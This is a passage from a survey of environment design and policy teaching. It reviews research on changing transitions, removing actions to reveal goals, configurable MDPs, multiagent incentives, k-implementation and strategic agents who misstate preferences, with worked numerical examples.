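The averages give more weight to situations that the agent is often in, so a change in a place it rarely visits adds little to the divergence. The divergence grows disproportionately with the size of a change. If a move normally succeeds with probability 0.9, lowering this to 0.8 has a divergence of about 0.04, while lowering it to 0.5 has one of about 0.51. A change that makes possible something the original environment ruled out has an infinite divergence. The measure therefore suits changes to the probabilities of existing outcomes, such as making a slope slippery, better than changes that add new outcomes, such as installing a door.

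Rabinovich and colleagues modelled the agent as learning by policy iteration, a standard algorithm in which the agent repeatedly calculates the value of every state under its current policy, then shifts towards the actions with the highest Q values. Like the agent that Wu and colleagues studied, it chooses partly at random, so its policy varies smoothly with the environment. This lets the designer search numerically for the best sequence of adjustments, provided the designer knows the agent's rewards, first policy and learning rule.

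The main tests used a four-by-four grid with randomly chosen heights. Uphill moves often failed or sent the agent in another direction, and downhill moves sometimes carried it too far. In the first test, the designer tried to help the agent learn the shortest path to a target cell faster. The agent found the path in three rounds instead of four, at a total cost to the designer of about 2.15.

In the second test, the designer wanted the agent to avoid the centre of the grid and walk along its edge. The agent learned this in four rounds, but the cost rose to about 7.17. By the end, the designer had adjusted the transitions so that two of the central cells acted like a hole, which the agent avoided because it would have struggled to climb out. The tests show that the method can work, but a saving of one round on one small terrain is weak evidence of how much faster it would make learning in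 general.

The third test used a two-by-two grid and a behaviour that bonuses on cells can't induce. The agent's favourite cell is the lower right, and the designer wants the agent to get there from the lower left by going up, across the top and down. To keep the agent from stopping on the way, each cell on this route must be worth more than the one before, so the lower-right cell must be worth the most. But that cell is next to the lower-left one, so the agent goes straight there. Larger bonuses don't help, because the lower-right cell must still be worth the most.

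Changing the transitions removes the conflict. For example, if the designer makes the direct move succeed in fewer than one attempt in three, the three-step route is quicker on average. Rabinovich and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that adjusted transitions could produce the circular route.

They concluded that none of the other teaching methods then available could accomplish the task. However, their argument applies only to rewards attached to states. A designer who can attach rewards to state-action pairs can reward the agent for moving up from the lower-left cell. Changing the transitions can't influence an agent that likes all states equally.

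### Removing actions to reveal a goal

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Researchers in this field have mostly studied designers who remove actions. The designer often doesn't mind which goal the agent pursues, but wants to find out early which one it is.

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced *worst-case distinctiveness*, a measure of how long an environment lets an agent keep its goal hidden. It is the largest number of steps the agent can take along an optimal path before its actions reveal its goal. The paper's method calculates which actions to remove to make this number as small as possible.

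*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) illustrates this with a grid. A robot starts in the middle of the bottom row, and its goal is four rows up and either two columns to the left or two columns to the right. The robot can move up four times without revealing its goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If the designer blocks the first move up, the robot must first move left or right, which reveals its goal immediately. The worst-case distinctiveness drops to zero, and both possible goals are still six steps away.

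This depends on the robot taking a shortest path. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) gave a similar example set in an airport, where a single barrier also reduced the measure from 4 to 0. But if people may take up to two steps more than necessary, the measure starts at 6 and that barrier doesn't lower it, so the designer needs three barriers. An observer can also improve its own view without changing the agent's options. *Goal recognition design with nonobservable actions* does this by choosing where to place sensors.

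### Redesigning for other objectives

In *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) study a designer who has the same utility function as the agent. The designer modifies the environment in advance to maximise the agent's expected performance when actions have uncertain results. A typical case is preparing a home for a robot vacuum cleaner.

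Keren and colleagues solve this problem in two ways. One treats the modifications as part of the planning problem, so that an ordinary planning program can choose them along with the agent's actions. The other searches through sets of modifications, using an estimate that never understates the best performance each set could lead to, so it can discard sets without losing the best one. A companion paper, *Redesigning Stochastic Environments for Maximized Utility* (Keren, Gal and colleagues, 2017), defines a more general problem that includes both this one and goal recognition design. Its tests on problems from a planning competition showed that the approach was feasible.

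Methods for these problems usually rely on shortcuts that work for only one objective. Pozanco and colleagues wanted a method that would accept any objective, and tried eight objectives. The designer may want to reveal the agent's goal or its exact plan early, or to keep either private. In the grid example, removing four actions forces the robot to take the same first four steps whichever goal it has. The other objectives concern how near the agent comes to certain places. For instance, an airport might want passengers to pass its shops, and an evacuation route should stay away from danger.

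Their algorithm, GER, has three stages:

1. It finds all the optimal plans for each possible goal. (It can also include plans that are slightly worse than optimal.)
2. It lists the actions worth removing. For objectives about revealing or hiding a goal or plan, these are only the actions that appear in the plans from the first stage. For objectives about distance, any action could matter.
3. It tries removing one action, then two, and so on. It rejects any change that makes a goal unreachable, and keeps the changes that score best with the fewest removals.

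GER is certain to find the best redesign if it has unlimited time and memory. But Pozanco and colleagues stopped each search after 15 minutes and stored at most 1,000 plans, so the redesigns they found are not guaranteed to be the best.

They tested GER on 2,400 problems, pairing each of 300 environments from five standard planning domains with each of the eight objectives. For worst-case distinctiveness, they compared GER with the fastest version of the 2014 method. The table gives averages for the problems that both methods improved. Neither method improved any problem in the fifth domain, which involved deliveries.

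| Domain | Original distinctiveness | After redesign, 2014 method | After redesign, GER | Seconds, 2014 method | Seconds, GER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| Depots | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 |
| Grid | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 345.0 | 8.1 |
| Competition grid | 11.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 119.9 | 1.1 |

GER was roughly 40 to 110 times faster, and its redesigns were at least as good. The older method has to solve new planning problems after every removal, while GER only has to compare the plans it has already found.

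However, GER improved only about 16 per cent of the problems for the four objectives about revealing or hiding goals and plans, and 27.5 per cent for those about distance. Some of the remaining environments may have had no room for improvement, but in others GER ran out of time. When there were many optimal plans, listing them could take the full 15 minutes and leave no time to try any removals. The speed comparison is good evidence about problems with few optimal plans, but much weaker evidence about large ones.

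### Configurable MDPs

In planning redesign, the designer usually finishes before the agent acts. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) studies environments that can change while the agent is learning. A configurable MDP has a set of possible transition models instead of one, and the aim is to find the model and policy that together give the highest expected reward. A racing driver, for example, can adjust the car as well as how they drive. Here the designer and the agent have the same aim, and may even be the same person.

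The algorithm of Metelli and colleagues improves the policy and the model together. In each round it picks a promising new policy and a promising new model, then moves part of the way towards them:

new policy = α · (promising policy) + (1 − α) · (current policy),

new model = β · (promising model) + (1 − β) · (current model).

The algorithm chooses α and β to maximise a guaranteed minimum improvement. This minimum is the gain that the change would bring if the agent kept visiting the same states as before, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The penalty is needed because a large change could take the agent to quite different states. Performance therefore never falls from one round to the next, which matters if the agent is an expensive machine. But the algorithm can get stuck at a solution that no small step improves, because reaching a better one may require performance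 to fall temporarily.

Metelli and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated student whose teacher could vary the difficulty of the exercises, and on a simulated racing car with adjustable stability and engine power. In the teaching problem, changing both the policy and the environment worked better than changing either alone. On one of the racetracks, the best engine setting was between the two extremes. The algorithm wasn't always the fastest, and it requires every possible transition model in advance.

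### When the designer and the agent want different things

*Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) gives the designer and the agent separate reward functions. For example, a supermarket owner arranges the shelves to sell more, while customers want to buy what they need and leave. In each episode, the designer picks one of a finite set of configurations of the environment, and the agent responds with a policy that is best for itself, breaking ties in the designer's favour. The designer knows how every configuration works but doesn't know the agent's rewards.

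One test problem shows why the best configuration isn't obvious. The agent tries to cross a three-by-three grid as quickly as possible, from the middle of the left side to an exit in the middle of the right side. The designer gains 1 for every step the agent spends in the central cell, and can place an obstacle there that blocks each attempt to move towards the exit with probability p. The obstacle holds the agent for an average of 1/(1 − p) steps, so a stronger obstacle holds it for longer, but if the obstacle is too strong the agent avoids the centre. Going round takes four steps, so ignoring other accidents on the way, the agent goes through the centre as long as 1 + 1/(1 − p) is at most 4. The designer does best with p at about two thirds, which holds the agent for three steps on average.

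A designer that doesn't know the agent's rewards has to find this value by trial and error. Ramponi and colleagues measure the designer's success by *regret*, which here means the total value it loses over all episodes by not using the best configuration from the start. UCB1, a standard method, treats each configuration as a slot machine with an unknown average payout. It keeps retrying poor configurations from time to time, in case its estimates of them are too low, so its regret never stops growing.

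The first algorithm of Ramponi and colleagues also uses the agent's actions. The designer records the action it sees the agent take in each state, at each step, under each configuration. Where it has no record, it assumes the agent will take the action that is best for the designer. It then chooses the configuration that looks best under these assumptions. If they are wrong, the agent soon takes a worse action for the designer, which lowers its estimate for that configuration. The designer needs to see what an agent with a fixed, deterministic policy does only once in each situation, so the total regret is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. This bound is proportional to M · H³ · S², where H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. For an agent that sometimes randomises, the bound is larger but still finite.

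The second algorithm also receives noisy measurements of the agent's rewards. These rewards are the same in every configuration, so an observation in one helps predict the agent's behaviour in the others. The designer can then rule out many configurations without trying them, and the limit on regret no longer has to grow with M. This requires the agent to have some chance of reaching every state in every configuration. In the obstacle problem, with 10 or 30 configurations, this algorithm stopped choosing poor ones in fewer than 500 episodes, while UCB1's regret was still rising after thousands. With three configurations in which the agent couldn't reach every state, the second algorithm did no better than the first, though both beat UCB1.

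In the static formulation of environment design, from the 2009 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the designer already knows how the agent will respond. Ramponi and colleagues describe environment design this way when they contrast it with their own approach, but in the dynamic formulation the agent's preferences are unknown, as they are in the setting Ramponi and colleagues study. The more important difference is that active indirect elicitation infers the agent's rewards, so it can predict the response to a change the designer has never tried. The first algorithm of Ramponi and colleagues does not infer them, so it has to test each configuration separately and needs a finite list of configurations.

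Their definition of regret also excludes the cost of changing the environment, which they acknowledge is typically higher than the cost of learning a policy. A supermarket that tried 30 layouts would have to move its shelves for each one, whereas a website can show every visitor a different layout at almost no expense.

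## Can one designer guide several agents at once?

A supermarket has one layout for all its customers, so any change has to work on many agents at once. How hard this is depends on whether the agents affect each other. One visitor's clicks on a website usually don't affect other visitors, but when drivers choose between two roads, each road gets slower as more of them take it.

### One set of bonuses for everyone

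*Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) extends policy teaching to multiple agents that don't interact. The agents have the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor, but each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ, which the designer knows. The designer wants all of them to follow the same target policy, and any agent that reaches a state can collect the bonus placed on it.

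Each agent adds its own IRL constraints. If Cₐ stands for the matrix (PπT − Pa)(I − γPπT)⁻¹ from the single-agent linear program, the condition for agent i is

Cₐ(Rᵢ + Δ) ≥ ε, which is the same as CₐΔ ≥ ε − CₐRᵢ.

The matrix Cₐ depends only on the transitions and the target policy, so the left-hand side of the second inequality is the same for every agent. The agents' rewards affect only the right-hand side, which is a lower limit on the left. With a hundred agents, the designer therefore needs to keep only the highest of the hundred limits for each state and action, and the resulting linear program is no larger than the program for one agent.

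Suppose the child in the three-state example has a sister who gets only 0.3 per step from being at home. With a margin of 0.1, he needs a bonus of 0.41 per step and she needs 0.71. A bonus of 0.71 brings them both home, but each then collects a discounted total of 6.39, although 3.69 would have been enough for the brother.

Guiding a group can also cost more per agent than guiding any one member alone. In a version of the knapsack example, two items weigh 10 and 30 for one agent, and 30 and 10 for another. The designer could get either agent alone to take both items for 40 in bonuses. To persuade both agents with the same bonuses, it must offer 30 for each item, so each agent collects 60. If the budget allows 50 per agent, the designer can teach either of them but not both.

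In such a case the linear program has no solution, and standard software reports this. As with a single agent, the cause is either a limit on the bonuses or a target policy that state rewards can't enforce for any agent. If state rewards can enforce the target, some set of bonuses makes it strictly best even for an agent with no preferences of its own, so CₐΔ is positive in every constraint. Multiplying these bonuses by a large enough number raises CₐΔ above every agent's lower limits.

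The designer may then want to teach as many agents as possible. Dufton and Larson suggest testing groups of agents, starting with the largest, until the linear program has a solution. If the designer expects to reach fewer than half of the agents, it should start with the smallest groups instead. This search is exhaustive, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups.

### Settling for similar behaviour

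A designer that can't teach every agent the exact target policy may accept something close to it. Dufton and Larson propose scoring each agent's policy by its similarity to the target, then maximising either the sum of the scores or the lowest score. Maximising the sum can leave a few agents with low scores if the others score highly, and maximising the lowest score protects against this.

They describe three kinds of similarity. Short-term similarity compares where the two policies are likely to take the agent next from each state. Medium-term similarity compares the paths, although they give no formula for it. Long-term similarity compares how much of its time the agent eventually spends in each state. If r is the list of these proportions for the agent and rT is the list for the target, the score is

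e^(−‖rT − r‖²),

which is 1 when the two lists are the same. The parents would get a perfect long-term score from a child who stops at the park on his way home, as long as he then stays at home.

An exact formulation for maximising long-term similarity quickly becomes too large to solve, so Dufton and Larson used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the incentives and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. They tested it on grids where the target policy was to walk to the centre and each agent had one randomly chosen favourite square. The search came within 0.01 per cent of the best possible score, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The running time of the linear program for exact teaching grew the same way, because finding the highest limits means checking every agent.

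However, the similarity test was easy. It used the same set-up as the test of the linear program, with a budget large enough to teach every agent the exact policy. It therefore provides little evidence about groups that the designer can't fully teach, which are the reason for using similarity scores.

### Promises that cost nothing

When agents affect each other, the designer can sometimes change their behaviour without paying anything. In *K-Implementation* (2011, first version 2003), Monderer and Tennenholtz consider a designer who can't change the rules of a game, forbid actions or fine the players. The designer can only promise them payments, which may depend on what all the players do.

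They assume only that no player chooses a *dominated* action. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other players do, and strictly better in at least one case. A set of promises is a *k-implementation* of the outcomes the designer wants if, once the players have ruled out their dominated actions, only wanted outcomes remain and the designer pays at most k in total in each of them. Promises that never come due don't count towards k.

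Two standard games show the difference. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can hunt hares alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Both games are symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

| Game | Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
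|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Cooperate (stag) | 4 | 0, or 2 with the promise |
| Stag hunt | Defect (hares) | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 3, or 4 with the promise | 0, or 2 with the promise |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 4 | 1 |

Without a promise, a hunter should hunt the stag only if the other hunter is more likely than not to do the same. Two cautious hunters may both settle for hares, although both would prefer the stag. If the designer promises 2 to anyone who hunts the stag alone, hunting the stag pays 1 more than hunting hares, whatever the other hunter does. Both then hunt the stag, so the designer pays nothing.

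The same trick can't work on a single agent, because the agent's behaviour alone determines which bonuses it collects. If it acts to get a bonus, the designer has to pay that bonus. In the stag hunt, whether the designer has to pay a hunter also depends on the other hunter, who has the same reason to cooperate.

The prisoner's dilemma is more expensive. A player whose partner cooperates gains 1 by defecting, so the designer has to pay each player 1 when both cooperate, for a total of 2. The designer must also promise 2 to a player who cooperates alone, but never has to pay it because both players cooperate.

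Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the same reasoning gives the price of any single outcome z in a finite game where every player has at least two actions:

k(z) = Σ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)].

The sum runs over the players, and the maximum over each player's actions xᵢ. Uᵢ is player i's original payoff, and z₋ᵢ means that the others do their part in z. The designer pays each player the most that player could gain by being the only one to deviate. An outcome is free exactly when nobody could gain this way, that is, when it is a *Nash equilibrium* of the original game. Catching the stag together is one, but cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma isn't.

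These prices depend on how the players treat ties. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payment of 1 makes cooperating and defecting equally good when the other player cooperates. Cooperation still dominates because it is strictly better when the other player defects (2 against 1), and this strict preference costs the designer nothing. But a player who is certain that the other will cooperate loses nothing by defecting, so a careful designer would pay slightly more than 1. Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, note that the extra amount can be as small as the designer likes, so requiring strict preferences everywhere doesn't raise the lower limit on the cost.

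### Choosing between equilibria

A promise can also settle which of several equilibria the players reach. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user who has the fast one alone gets 6, and a user who has the slow one alone gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets half as much, 3 from the fast one or 2 from the slow one. The designer promises to pay the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now the first user's dominant choice and the slow one is the second user's, so they choose different providers and the designer pays nothing.

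This always gives the first user the better service. For a fairer result, the designer can toss a coin and privately tell one user to take the fast provider and the other to take the slow one, so that each gets 5 on average. To make following the advice dominant, the designer promises a large payment to a user who follows it when the other doesn't. This payment is 2M + 1, where M is the largest payoff in the game, so here the designer promises 13. Since both users then follow the advice, the designer again pays nothing.

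### What the promises depend on

The players have to believe that the designer would pay. If the hunters think there is only a 40 per cent chance that it will, the promise of 2 is worth 0.8 to a hunter left alone with the stag. Hares are worth 1 in that case, so a hunter who expects the other to hunt hares will hunt them too. Raising the promise would help only if the hunters believed the larger promise as much as the smaller one.

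The designer must also be able to pay, because somebody may make a mistake. If the designer promised each of a hundred hunters 2 in case another failed to turn up, a single absence would cost it 198. Monderer and Tennenholtz acknowledge that system failures could leave the designer paying for offers it never expected to honour.

They also mention collusion as a problem for future work, and their example with the two service providers is vulnerable to it. If both users choose the fast provider, they get 3 each and the first also collects 10, for a total of 16. If they separate as the designer intends, they get only 10 between them. The users could therefore agree to share the fast provider and split the money, and the designer would pay 10 for the congestion it wanted to prevent. Promises of 1 and 4 would have been enough to make the intended choices dominant, and the users could then get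 at most 8 by colluding. A designer is therefore safer promising no more than necessary, even when it expects to pay nothing.

Finally, the designer has to know the game and see what everyone does. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, the player knows which of two games is being played but the designer doesn't, and the designer wants action U in the first game and action D in the second. To get U in the first game, the promise for U has to exceed the promise for D by at least 7. To get D in the second, the promise for U has to be at least 1 lower than the promise for D. No pair of promises meets both conditions, so the designer can't get what it wants however much it promises.

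A designer can sometimes guide agents without seeing their private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz also study auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods. A complete bid for 20 goods needs a value for each of more than a million bundles, so a designer might want everyone to bid only on bundles from a short list. The designer can't see what the goods are worth to the bidders, but it can see whether they keep to the list, and it promises to reward those who do if anyone else doesn't. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that, for suitable lists, the designer can get everyone to keep to the list without paying anything in a standard type of auction, provided the auctioneer never gives bidders goods that add nothing to the value of their bids.

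### Promises with other aims

The designer need not want what is good for the players. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* with two arrested bank robbers who work for Al Capone. Their payoffs, measured in years of prison avoided, are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, with silence as cooperation and testifying as defection. Without payments, each testifies and serves three years. With the payments calculated above, Capone gets both to stay silent, and each serves one year. This saves a total of four years of prison, for payments worth two years.

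The robbers also have a third option, to confess, which on its own gets them both four years. The police promise a robber who confesses a two-year reduction if his partner testifies, and freedom plus a reward if his partner stays silent. These promises make confessing the dominant choice for both. When both confess, neither promise applies, so they serve four years each, which adds two years to their combined sentence.

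Players can also promise to pay each other, which may leave them worse off as a group. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example with two drivers heading towards each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. Both get 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. The first driver makes a binding promise to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. Going straight is now better for the first driver whatever the second does, so the second does best to swerve. The first driver never has to pay the 20, but the drivers' combined payoff is 2, when it could have been 3.

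Geffner and colleagues propose that players make their promises in small steps, with a cap on each step, and continue only if everyone agrees. If a player tries to exploit the process, the others can stop it before much has changed. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, this allows the players to reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that leaves everyone better off than in an equilibrium of the original game. The players may still fail to reach one, because they have to agree on how to divide the gains.

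### When several outcomes would do

The price formula applies to a single outcome. As in policy teaching, the problem becomes much harder if the designer would accept any of several outcomes and wants the cheapest. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that this problem is NP-hard, but Eidenbenz and colleagues found an error in it. Deng and colleagues later proved it for games with six players. They also proved it for two players, using a broader definition of dominance in which an action also counts as dominated if a random mixture of other actions beats it.

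Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, proved that the problem is NP-hard with only two players, even without such mixtures and even if the designer only wants to know whether it can succeed without paying anything. The main difficulty is choosing which wanted action should dominate each unwanted one. Chen and colleagues also proved NP-hardness for a supposedly easier version, in which every wanted action has to remain undominated and for which Monderer and Tennenholtz had given a fast algorithm. They do have an efficient algorithm for many games with few players and few actions.

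Most of this work concerns single-round games. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies two-player Markov games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A Markov game is an MDP with more than one player. The paper's algorithm changes the rewards nearly as little as possible to make a chosen pair of policies the only equilibrium. This requires stronger assumptions about the players than k-implementation does, because a policy that is best in equilibrium may be a poor choice against an opponent who doesn't play their equilibrium policy.

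## What is a static agent, and what if the agent looks ahead?

When the parents search for a bonus that works, they treat each of the child's walks as reliable evidence of what he likes. This is reasonable only if he is a static agent. For him to be static, his tastes must stay the same, he must plan well and in a way his parents understand, and he must value a bonus as much as they expect. He also must not refuse an offer in the hope of a better one.

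### The parts of the assumption

The table lists assumptions 1 to 7 from Zhang and Parkes's workshop paper, along with the results that depend on each one and the paper's comments on mild violations.

| | Assumption | What needs it | Mild violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are finitely many states and actions | The matrices in the IRL constraints | No comment |
| 2 | The agent's rewards have a known maximum size | The proof that the search ends | No comment |
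| 3 | The agent can find its optimal policy | The IRL constraints | No major problem |
| 4 | The designer observes the agent's policy | Writing down the constraints after each offer | Samples of the agent's paths can help |
| 5 | Incentives simply add to the agent's rewards | The linear program, and every inference from a response | No comment |
| 6 | The agent's rewards persist | Combining constraints from different rounds | No major problem |
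| 7 | The agent ignores future incentives | Treating each response as honest | No major problem |

A designer that already knows the agent's rewards depends mainly on assumptions 3 and 5. The last two assumptions become important when the designer has to learn the rewards, because it then combines evidence from several rounds, and the agent's behaviour in one round affects the next offer.

Zhang and Parkes admit that assumptions 3, 6 and 7 are hard to satisfy. They think it is enough if the agent can almost plan, its rewards are almost constant, and it thinks mostly about the current interaction. They don't prove this or say how large a violation can be. The strictness margin allows for small changes in the agent's rewards, up to about 0.01 per step in the three-state example.

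But the margin protects only the offer, not what the parents infer from a refusal. Suppose home is normally worth 0.6 per step to the child, but only 0.5 while noisy relatives are visiting. If the visit lasts for five walks, he refuses all five offers, and the parents conclude that no bonus within their budget can bring him home. After the relatives leave, a bonus of 0.41 would work, but the parents have given up. The method never discards old constraints, so a temporary change can cause a permanent error.

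Assumption 3 also requires some patience from the designer, because Zhang and Parkes allow the agent time to adjust to a new incentive. If the child needs a week to get used to a bonus, parents who judge by his first walk will mistake his slow adjustment for a refusal.

Assumption 5 fails if, for example, a bonus of b is worth only 0.8b to the child. Suppose home is worth 0.7 to him. He refuses 0.227 and 0.341, then accepts 0.398, so the search succeeds. But after the second refusal, his parents wrongly believe that home is worth at most 0.659. This error is harmless while they adjust only this bonus, because they respond to each refusal by offering more. It could matter if they used their estimate to predict how he would react to a fence.

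### A decision rule that the designer knows

In their 2009 framework paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed decision function, that the designer knows this function, and that the agent notices every feature of the environment that affects its decision. If a child hasn't heard about the bonus, he will go to the park, and his parents will think he refused it.

In policy teaching, knowing the decision rule includes knowing the discount factor. On the four-by-four grid, a bonus of about 8.2 at home gets the child out of the park if his discount factor is 0.7. If it is 0.6, the bonus has to exceed about 10.1. Parents who assume 0.7 will see him turn down a bonus of 8.3 and conclude that he likes the park more than he does, when he is actually more impatient than they assumed. Observing more walks in the same environment may not correct this mistake.

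### A myopic agent can still plan ahead

Assumption 7 says that the agent is "myopically rational", meaning that it takes the current bonuses as given and ignores how its behaviour might change the next offer. It can still plan more than one step ahead. The child on the grid, for example, plans a six-step walk home and weighs it against staying in the park forever.

A child who thinks about the next offer may have a good reason to refuse this one. Suppose home is really worth 0.9 per step to him, so any bonus above 0.1 makes it better than the park. His parents don't know this, and they first offer 0.227. If he accepts, he gains 0.127 per step compared with the park, and his parents stop searching and offer the same bonus on every later walk. If he refuses, they conclude that home is worth less to him than they thought and raise the offer to 0.341, which would give him a gain of 0.241 per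 step.

Let w be the weight he gives to the next walk relative to the present one, so that the walk after next has weight w². This is separate from the discount factor γ, which applies within a walk. Accepting now is worth 0.127 × (1 + w + w² + …). Refusing once and accepting the next offer is worth 0.241 × (w + w² + …), which equals w × 0.241 × (1 + w + w² + …). He therefore refuses if w × 0.241 is greater than 0.127, which means w is above about 0.53.

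The same calculation applies to each later offer.

| Offer | Bonus per step | Child's gain per step | Discounted cost to the parents | He refuses if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.127 | 2.04 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.241 | 3.07 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.398 | 0.298 | 3.58 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.326 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.340 | 3.96 | – |

He accepts the fifth offer however patient he is, because if he refused again, his parents would have no explanation for his behaviour and would give up. A very patient child therefore wastes four walks and gets a bonus that costs his parents 3.96. They could have brought him home for 0.99, including the margin.

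The parents can't detect this from his behaviour, because a child who really values home at 0.57 would also refuse the first four offers and accept the fifth. But to exploit his parents this precisely, the child has to know how they choose their offers and when they will stop.

### Why a patient agent still reaches the target

Zhang and Parkes acknowledge at the end of their conference paper that it doesn't handle strategic agents, which may misrepresent their preferences. But in a footnote in their workshop paper, they claim that a simple teaching rule can still teach a strategic agent the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the policy is teachable. The framework paper repeats the claim and cites in support Zhang and colleagues' other 2009 paper, on policy teaching with a fixed target.

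Their explanation is that the agent wants the incentives to continue. It may try to influence the offers, but it won't want the designer to give up. The reasoning can be filled in as follows:

1. The strictness margin limits the number of failed offers, as in the hypercube argument for the search. An agent that never settles on the target can therefore collect bonuses in only a limited number of rounds before the designer gives up.
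2. If the target is teachable with the required margin, honest responses will eventually lead to an incentive that makes the target better for the agent than its old behaviour without incentives. The agent can then enjoy this gain in every later round.
3. If the agent is patient enough, even a small gain that continues forever is worth more than larger gains that soon end. Any plan that makes the designer give up is therefore worse than responding honestly, so the agent's best plan, whether honest or not, ends at the target.

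In the knapsack example, a patient agent is easier to teach than a myopic one. When the designer offers 26 for each of the items that weigh 20 and 30, a myopic agent takes only the lighter item and gains 6, because taking both would gain it only 2. If the designer will withdraw both bonuses for good unless the agent takes both items, the agent has to choose between gaining 6 once and gaining 2 in every round. It prefers the second if w is above two thirds. This works as long as the designer keeps watching and would withdraw the bonuses if the agent stopped taking both items.

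Teachability is still necessary, no matter how patient the agent is. If the second item weighed 33, the total weight would be 53, and the agent would lose 1 in every round by taking both items, however the prices divided the total of 52.

The framework paper adds two conditions. The designer must have an *indicator goal function*, which is 1 if the agent makes the target decision and 0 otherwise, whatever the incentives cost. A designer who would settle for less gives the agent another reason to lie. For example, the parents may prefer that the child comes straight home but accept a stop at the park on the way. If a bonus within their limits could persuade him to skip the park, he can pretend it couldn't, and they may settle for the route he prefers.

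The agent must also prefer any environment the designer might create to the current one. Bonuses usually satisfy this condition, but tolls don't. In the example with two roads, a toll of 1.2 raises the cost of the short route from 1 to 2.2, so a myopic driver takes the long route at a cost of 2. Suppose 1.2 is the highest toll the town may charge, and the town will abolish it if the driver still takes the short route. By paying the toll once, the driver loses 0.2 on that trip and saves 1 on every later trip. This is worthwhile if w is above one sixth, so a sufficiently patient driver will pay once to get the toll abolished.

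The argument shows that the agent will eventually accept an offer, but not which one, so the designer may still pay more than necessary. The parents' offers always stay within their budget of 4, but a patient child can make them spend nearly all of it. He can also delay the result, because every refusal means a missed walk. An indicator goal function doesn't account for the extra spending or the delay.

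### The problem as a game

Zhang and colleagues also describe environment design in game-theoretic terms. If the designer knows the agent's parameters, the designer moves first by choosing a change to the environment, and the agent then makes its decision. The agent's decision function gives its best response to every possible change. Together, the designer's best change and this decision function form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

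If the designer has to learn the agent's parameters, the two play this game repeatedly. A myopic agent gives its best response in each round without considering later rounds, and the elicitation method relies on these honest responses. An agent that looks ahead may prefer some environments to others and try to steer the designer towards them, so its best response within one round may not be best over the whole game.

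The patience result describes the agent's best response to a designer that follows a known rule, but it doesn't show that following the rule is the designer's best response. In the knapsack example, the designer threatened to withdraw its bonuses after one refusal. If the agent refuses anyway, a designer that cares only about reaching the target has nothing to lose by trying again, so the agent may not believe the threat. The search method eventually stops, but only because no honest agent could have behaved as this one did. A designer that suspects dishonesty should instead keep making offers, which gives the agent less reason to accept one.

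### Incentive decision processes

In the *incentive decision processes* of Reddi and Brunskill (2012), the designer minimises its expected total cost over all its interactions with the agent, including what it loses while learning. But Reddi and Brunskill simplify the agent's problem. The agent chooses from the same list of actions each time and takes the one with the highest immediate reward, without planning through a sequence of states.

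They give the example of a landlord who pays for a tenant's heating. The tenant's favourite temperature is the most expensive for the landlord. Each time, the landlord can offer one payment for choosing one lower temperature, and the tenant accepts or refuses. The landlord doesn't know how large a payment the tenant would need for each temperature, but does know how likely different amounts are.

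Suppose heating costs the landlord 100 a month at the tenant's favourite temperature and 40 at a lower one. The lower temperature bothers the tenant as much as losing either 9 or 29 a month, and the two are equally likely. An offer of 30 a month always works and brings the landlord's monthly cost to 70. An offer of 10 has a 50% chance of working, and the monthly cost is 50 if it does. If the tenant refuses it, the landlord pays 100 that month and offers 30 from then on.

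Over H months, always offering 30 costs 70H, while starting with 10 costs 60H + 15 on average. The landlord should therefore offer 30 if only one month remains, but start with 10 if two or more remain.

In general, this is a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which the decision maker can't see the current state. Here the hidden state is the set of payments the tenant would accept. Such problems are usually very hard because the decision maker's beliefs can take infinitely many values. Reddi and Brunskill showed that with one alternative action, the landlord only needs to track the lowest and highest payments that might be the true minimum. An acceptance lowers the upper limit and a refusal raises the lower one, while the relative probabilities of the remaining payments stay the same. With ten possible payments, there are only 55 such ranges, and an ordinary MDP can represent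 the problem.

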